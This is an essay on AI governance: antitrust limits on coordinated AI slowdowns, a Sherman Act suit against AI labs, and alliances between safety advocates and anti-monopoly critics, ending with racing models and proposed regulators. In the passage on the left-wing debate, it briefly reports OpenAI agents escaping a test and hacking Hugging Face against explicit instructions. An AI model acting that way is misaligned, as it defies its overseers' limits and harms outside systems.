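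Gebru's charge in October that this was regulatory capture is partly right. The companies agreed to the terms that will apply to them, and nobody outside can enforce those terms directly, though the FTC might be able to treat a company's public promise of an audit as deceptive if the company doesn't carry it out. But capture in the full sense also requires a stricter policy that the companies avoided, and there wasn't an obvious one at the federal level. In the week after Amodei's essay, Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

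The pledges could more easily displace enforcement of existing law. Karpf cites Khan's point that the FTC could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The agency would need no new statute to do this, but an official could cite a signed accord as an excuse not to try.

Amodei has since asked for more than pledges. According to Parekh's December newsletter *Pacing 2.0*, Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. The proposal is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid binding law. Still, more than two months after the first essay, the industry's main federal obligations from the episode were ones it had volunteered for.

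### Agreements between competitors

Amodei knew that his second step had a legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the talks between companies, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, joined Altman in supporting the essay on the day it appeared. Two days later Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

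#### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

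If Anthropic finds that a trick makes chatbots give instructions for malware and tells OpenAI, both companies can fix the flaw, and each still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and see little harm, unless the companies also exchanged prices or launch plans. If they instead agree that neither will release a more capable model before June, each gives up the freedom to beat the other, and customers wait longer for a better product. Antitrust lawyers would call that a limit on output or innovation, and it resembles what cartels do. A common standard, such as a promise not to release any model that fails a particular test, falls between these two cases.

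A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the fear was justified. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason covers an agreement's effects on competition, and that nobody can defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is unreasonable. He added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

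Amodei argues that commercial competition encourages a "race to the bottom" on safety, which is very close to what the engineers argued. A company could try to distinguish the case, since the engineers' ban covered every job, however harmless, while a pacing agreement might cover only models that fail a specific test. It could also argue that safer models are better products. But the Court seems to have ruled out the most natural defence of a slowdown, that competition is making AI dangerous. It left Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous. The judges had reason to be wary of letting industries decide, since in 1969 the Justice Department had sued American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls.

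#### The lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying customers nationwide and seek an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat the essay as an offer and the replies from Amodei's rivals as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

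The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to private agreements between the most powerful companies controlling AI safety, and said that AI "could kill us all" if they do.

The case has weaknesses. Executives can publicly endorse the same idea without agreeing to do anything. Courts also protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even when it would hurt their rivals, though the plaintiffs don't object to lobbying or to asking for an exemption. A slowdown announced on a Saturday seems unlikely to have made a subscription worth less by the following Friday, but for an injunction the plaintiffs need only show a threatened loss. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is probably their most useful evidence, depending on what the work was.

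#### Whether to grant an exemption

Officials reacted coldly to the idea of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who partly dissented from the FTC's report on AI partnerships and now chairs the agency, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are less contradictory than he implied, since after the engineers' case a company that wants to coordinate on safety grounds has to ask the government. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the "narrow waiver" for conversations in Amodei's essay. The narrower idea also had support before September. Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add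 AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried earlier in the year to put a limited exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) present the antitrust reformers' case against an exemption. Hanley has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute. They argue that the call for an exemption "is a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

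The lawyer Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. He wants policy to allow more room for such cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition law. He later took up the harder case of a coordinated pause in the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), warning that antitrust law might prevent even a verified one.

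Other antitrust specialists mostly fall between these positions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

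A serious gap in guidance is that a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress addressed this problem in a 1984 law on cooperative research. Companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. A similar law for safety testing would meet most of Felstead's concern without letting companies agree to limit output. EU law offers less protection. Constantin notes that Brussels abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

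A slowdown would give the companies that agreed to it market power only if it also bound outsiders, since cartels tend to fail when outsiders can expand. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down while the makers of Kimi did not, an open-weight model about three months behind would soon catch up. The three companies would spend less on racing one another but lose their lead over everyone else. Amodei's plan does aim to extend the limits to other companies and eventually to China. That may well be necessary for safety, since a pause protects nobody if one capable developer ignores it, but it would also make the agreement valuable to incumbents. Of the four routes, this is the best-supported account of what companies could gain, although the administration's hostility makes a broad exemption unlikely for now.

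### The rules companies have opposed

The largest companies have mostly not welcomed safety regulation, though they should have if it were a good way to keep out rivals. OpenAI lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, as TIME reported the month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic was more favorable, but only after amendments it had requested. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes AI executives who backed Trump's deregulation and then complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Even the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticizes an aggressive campaign against AI regulation,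 which the industry would have little reason to tolerate if regulation protected it.

This record is strong evidence against the claim that companies in general want costly rules. It fits much better with the claim that extinction talk helps them through voluntary pledges, because a company that fights binding law may be happy to sign an accord. Karpf's narrower claim, that Anthropic wants the government to require the tests Anthropic already runs, is consistent with OpenAI and Meta lobbying in the other direction, since companies differ in what they want.

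Anthropic's draft bill fits Karpf's suspicion only in part. The company had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes its terms. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

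A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance costs would have written a stricter bill. The clause on state laws better fits the critics' worry about pledges, since it would have replaced binding rules with a weaker federal one. But AI safety advocates were among those who attacked the bill, saying it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Companies may still make use of extinction talk, but in this case the people who campaign on extinction risk were not acting on Anthropic's behalf.

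## Whether the critics and safety advocates could work together

AI safety advocates and antitrust reformers both distrust laws that AI companies write for themselves, but having a common opponent doesn't make them allies. An alliance can take three forms, from loosest to closest. Two groups can back the same measure for different reasons, share a diagnosis of what is wrong and who caused it, or share a message, using the same slogans and appearing at the same events. Sharing a message is the riskiest, because each group seems to endorse whatever its partners say.

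In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, and another because the species might yield a medicine, but both can vote for the same law. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this kind of agreement for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that people working on AI's near-term and long-term problems weaken each other by quarrelling, and that the chance to shape policy may not last. An inspector with the power to demand a model's records could check them for both racial bias and signs of deception.

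### California

The best example of cooperation is a pair of California bills. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies, co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 through its California arm. The other sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode Justice. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

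The bill also included CalCompute, a plan for a public cloud computing cluster that start-ups and university researchers could use without renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This gave an anti-monopoly group its own reason to support a bill about catastrophe, and the $100 million threshold spared small companies the costs of complying. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of its thresholds, arguing that a smaller, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one.

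A year later, he signed SB 53, which Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm sponsored with another safety group, the Secure AI Project. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply to companies that train models above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so legislators could vote for it without agreeing about extinction.

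Each partner got less than it had wanted from SB 53, the law their alliance produced. The law has no shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent catastrophe. CalCompute has not yet produced any public computers. The law provides only for a consortium to draw up a plan, if the legislature funds it, with a report due by the start of 2027.

A broader alliance formed in 2025 against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute saw new solidarities in that fight, but cautioned in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that "it's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

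### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is an attempt to agree on what people do want. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, announced the declaration's 33 principles in March. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote the principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The signatories include the safety groups ControlAI and Pause AI, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Economic Security Project, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against Big Tech.

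Under one of the five themes, "Avoiding Concentration of Power", the signatories oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and exemptions from regulatory oversight, and they call for broadly shared prosperity and democratic authority over major changes to work and society. Elsewhere they reject regulatory capture and ask for developer liability, with criminal penalties for some executives. They also want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

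This diagnosis is shared but vague. The declaration states only that monopolies "must be avoided", which is less definite than the Open Markets Institute's remedies. The Project Liberty Institute signed it and noted that the mechanisms for ensuring competition would need elaboration.

AI Now, Open Markets and Gebru's institute, DAIR, are not among the roughly 300 organisations listed, and Khan, Gebru and Bender are not among the individual signatories. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, since nobody has published a list of who was asked. Anyone who thinks "superintelligence" is a marketing word would find the clause on it hard to accept. But Meredith Whittaker signed, although she has long been sceptical of extinction warnings. She is the president of the Signal Foundation, and she co-founded AI Now and later advised Khan's FTC.

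The declaration's supporters have also borrowed the critics' language. In the press release, the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, warns of extraordinary power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines". He also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate group of more than 50 organisations that attacks "a handful of corporations" on its website for deciding everyone's future. The campaign group Ekō names Elon Musk and Sam Altman in its petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and says that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out". An AI ethics critic could agree with almost all of this, except the suggestion that AI might wipe people out.

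### Two assemblies

Two gatherings in autumn 2026 show how far apart the critics' and safety advocates' messages still are. Curi (2026) previewed the Pro-Human Assembly and its announced speakers in *Scoop*. Yildirim (2026) reported from the People's AI Assembly in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*.

| | Pro-Human Assembly | People's AI Assembly |
|---|---|---|
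| Date and place | 15 September, Washington | 19 October, New York |
| Organisers | Future of Life Institute | AI Now and the media group More Perfect Union |
| Speakers | Senator Bernie Sanders, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, union and church leaders | New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani, Khan, and the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao |
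| Demands | Human control of AI, protection of children, and safety as important as innovation | A wider pause on data centres, accountability under existing law, no antitrust exemption |
| Main danger | Reckless acceleration towards AI that people may not control, with harm to jobs and children along the way | Companies imposing AI on the public while the federal government stands aside |

The Washington event was a broad coalition in which extinction was one concern among several. Coxon had just left Anthropic over safety fears. In his statement to Axios, Bannon mostly accused "Oligarchs" of having lied about the dangers. Megan Garcia, another speaker, had lost her son to suicide after he interacted with a chatbot.

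In New York, Mamdani complained that talk of an arms race with China pushes humanistic concerns aside. Khan said companies did not need "any type of antitrust exemption" to make sure their products weren't hacking other governments. She treated AI systems that hack governments as a real danger but disagreed with the companies about the remedy. Safety advocates who distrust those companies could agree with her.

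Coda Story titled its report on the New York event "Who will get to define the danger?", according to AI Now Institute's *Press*. The coverage of the two assemblies names no speakers in common. The two groups agree about who is behaving badly, but they present the danger to the public separately.

### The argument on the left

The dispute is sharpest among people who agree about capitalism. In early September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had a new safety regime. Leigh Phillips defended this kind of concern in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, though many of the magazine's readers were on the other side of the debate.

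Those opponents call extinction talk "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. Phillips concedes that Silicon Valley oversold crypto and the Metaverse, and that earlier scares about nanotechnology and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider came to nothing. He replies that wolves existed even though the boy who cried wolf raised false alarms. He points to the OpenAI agents that escaped their test and hacked Hugging Face despite explicit instructions not to use the web, and to the people inside Anthropic who are frightened. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

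The wolf story shows only that false alarms don't settle whether the danger is real. Hubinger's number is an opinion, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence about control, but much more would have to happen to cause extinction. The magazine editor Nathan Robinson was right to ask how AI would cause it, and whether that involved a robot making a virus in a secret lab. Safety advocates usually answer that no robot would be needed, because companies already make DNA to order and an AI could pay or trick people into doing the rest. That is a possible mechanism, but describing it does little to show how likely extinction is.

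The technology writer Paris Marx had already responded to Sanders himself. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) argues that the senator bases policy on the industry's exaggerations, and cites a video in which Sanders asks the chatbot Claude leading questions and gets the answers they suggest. Marx prefers Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who consults experts sceptical of the industry's story. Marx disagrees with Sanders about why to support the national data-centre moratorium that he and Ocasio-Cortez introduced together, but has few objections to the moratorium itself.

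People who disagree about extinction risk can still back the same bill, though this gets harder as the bill gets stricter. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible loses nothing if Congress bans it, but a critic like Bender would object that a ban leads the public to think the companies might really build it.

### Partners on the right

Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies support the declaration. In its press release, the institute's Michael Toscano accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Gebru and Torres also criticize transhumanism, but for its roots in eugenics.

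Such differences do little harm when groups only need to support the same vote. Blackburn led the Senate amendment that removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and she did not have to agree with AI Now about anything else. Sharing a platform with Bannon is riskier for researchers who study surveillance and discrimination, because their credibility depends partly on the trust of the people affected. Safety advocates have less to lose by it, and they have more need of Republican allies while a Republican is president.

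### Open-weight models

The two camps also disagree about open-weight models, which increase competition but cannot be recalled once released. The declaration leaves this unresolved. It demands an off-switch for "human operators", a term that could mean whoever runs a downloaded copy or the company that trained the model.

The California bills came closer to an answer. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but many supporters of open models still feared that developers would be liable for what strangers might do with released models. SB 53 requires plans and reports, which a developer can provide whether or not it releases its model's weights. That compromise works as long as the worst harm a model could cause is tolerable. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the two sides would have to decide whether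 anyone may release its weights, and disclosure wouldn't settle that question.

### Would more competition make a race worse?

Antitrust reformers want more companies competing in AI, but many safety advocates think competition makes companies reckless. A well-known model that supports this worry comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

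Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At full enmity, the team minds that as much as a disaster.

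Suppose enmity is full and every team knows every other team's capability. The leader can then afford a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team, up to the maximum of 1. If it were more careful than that, the second team could drop all precautions and overtake it. Adding teams tends to shrink the gap between the best two, and the winner becomes less careful. The model gives these chances of disaster:

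| Number of teams | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |

When capability varies more, as in the right-hand column, leads are larger and the winner can take more care. The percentages are not forecasts. More surprisingly, information raises the risk of disaster. If two teams with a maximum capability of 1 don't know even their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent. This could be a problem for transparency laws if companies end up publishing how capable their models are as well as how careful they have been.

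An antitrust reformer would reject at least three of the model's assumptions. The first is that one team wins everything. Open-weight models now follow the leaders within months, so coming second may not be a catastrophe for a business. Safety advocates reply that an AI able to improve its successors could turn a short lead into a permanent one, which is what Coxon fears. The model describes the situation fairly well if he is right, but not if progress stays gradual.

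The second is that recklessness has no penalty except disaster itself, because the model has no courts or regulators. In Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026), Khan proposes enforcing existing law against dangerous AI products. That would make carelessness expensive long before a disaster, at least for harms a company could pay for. Extinction is not one of them, since no court could collect damages afterward.

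The third is that a lone team is perfectly safe because it has nobody to outrun. Real monopolists can be complacent, and their customers can't leave. Concentration doesn't end racing either. In a market with two big manufacturers, Boeing rushed its 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus plane, and two of the MAX planes crashed.

The model also conflicts with antitrust less than it first appears to. With full information, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so rules that stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, or that open up app stores, needn't make anyone less careful, though funding another frontier developer might. The model's other remedy, reducing enmity, is more of a problem for reformers. Companies that share profits or promise to help each other have less reason to race, but competition law exists partly to prevent such arrangements.

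### Pausing data centres

People who agree on little else already support a moratorium on new data centres. About seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, as Liza Featherstone notes in Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026). They object to higher power bills, noise and pressure on water supplies. Safety advocates can support a moratorium because training more powerful models takes more computing power.

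New York was the first state to impose a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order halts projects that use more than 50 megawatts until the state has reviewed their environmental impact. The legislature has passed a bill that would lower the limit to 20 megawatts and set renewable energy and labour standards for projects above 5 megawatts. Mamdani said at the People's AI Assembly that he would press Hochul to sign it.

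New York's pause is a weak safety measure because companies can build data centres in Texas instead, and because it ends with an environmental review, whatever AI models can do by then. The federal bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced would stop companies from avoiding a pause by building in another state. That pause would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers, but the partners would disagree about which laws were enough. Someone living near a data centre might settle for cheaper electricity, while a safety advocate would want proof that people can control the models.

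The moratorium has a drawback for antitrust reformers too, though they seldom mention it. A freeze on construction makes existing data centres more valuable, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of them. New York's size limits let a small entrant build a data centre, but not one large enough to train a frontier model. Reformers who want a freeze should also want the utility rules for cloud computing that Open Markets proposed, because without them the freeze will protect the companies that already own data centres.

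### Limits set by a public regulator

A legal limit on dangerous development would suit both camps better. Companies don't need an agreement with one another to obey a law, so they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, and Hanley and Rao's objection to one would not apply. A minimum safety standard would also weaken the trade-off in the racing model, since a team couldn't win by dropping below the standard, however many rivals it had.

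Khan wants public rules as well as enforcement of existing law. Days after the companies signed their September accord with the White House, she called on Congress to help regulate AI and said that self-regulation by big tech had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes many competing proposals before the midterm elections. It also reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much technology law, favoured a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

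Some of the resulting bills include something each camp wants. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The most ambitious, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Khan favors liability as a remedy, and many safety advocates want the limit on speed.

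None of the three would override stronger state laws, which matters to Zephyr Teachout, a scholar of monopoly power. According to The Nation, she wrote that "Preemption is the real story", referring to the use of federal law to cancel state laws. A safety group that gave up state laws in exchange for a federal regulator would lose her support, and probably that of most antitrust reformers.

The hard part is deciding what the regulator would measure. Khlaaf would want the methods engineers use for other dangerous systems, and many safety advocates would want limits that apply before anyone has demonstrated harm. A law could do both by requiring ordinary safety engineering of every large developer and imposing stricter limits once a model passes a specified test of dangerous ability. Critics who think no model will ever pass such a test could accept the stricter limits as harmless, provided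 that the companies don't write the test. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
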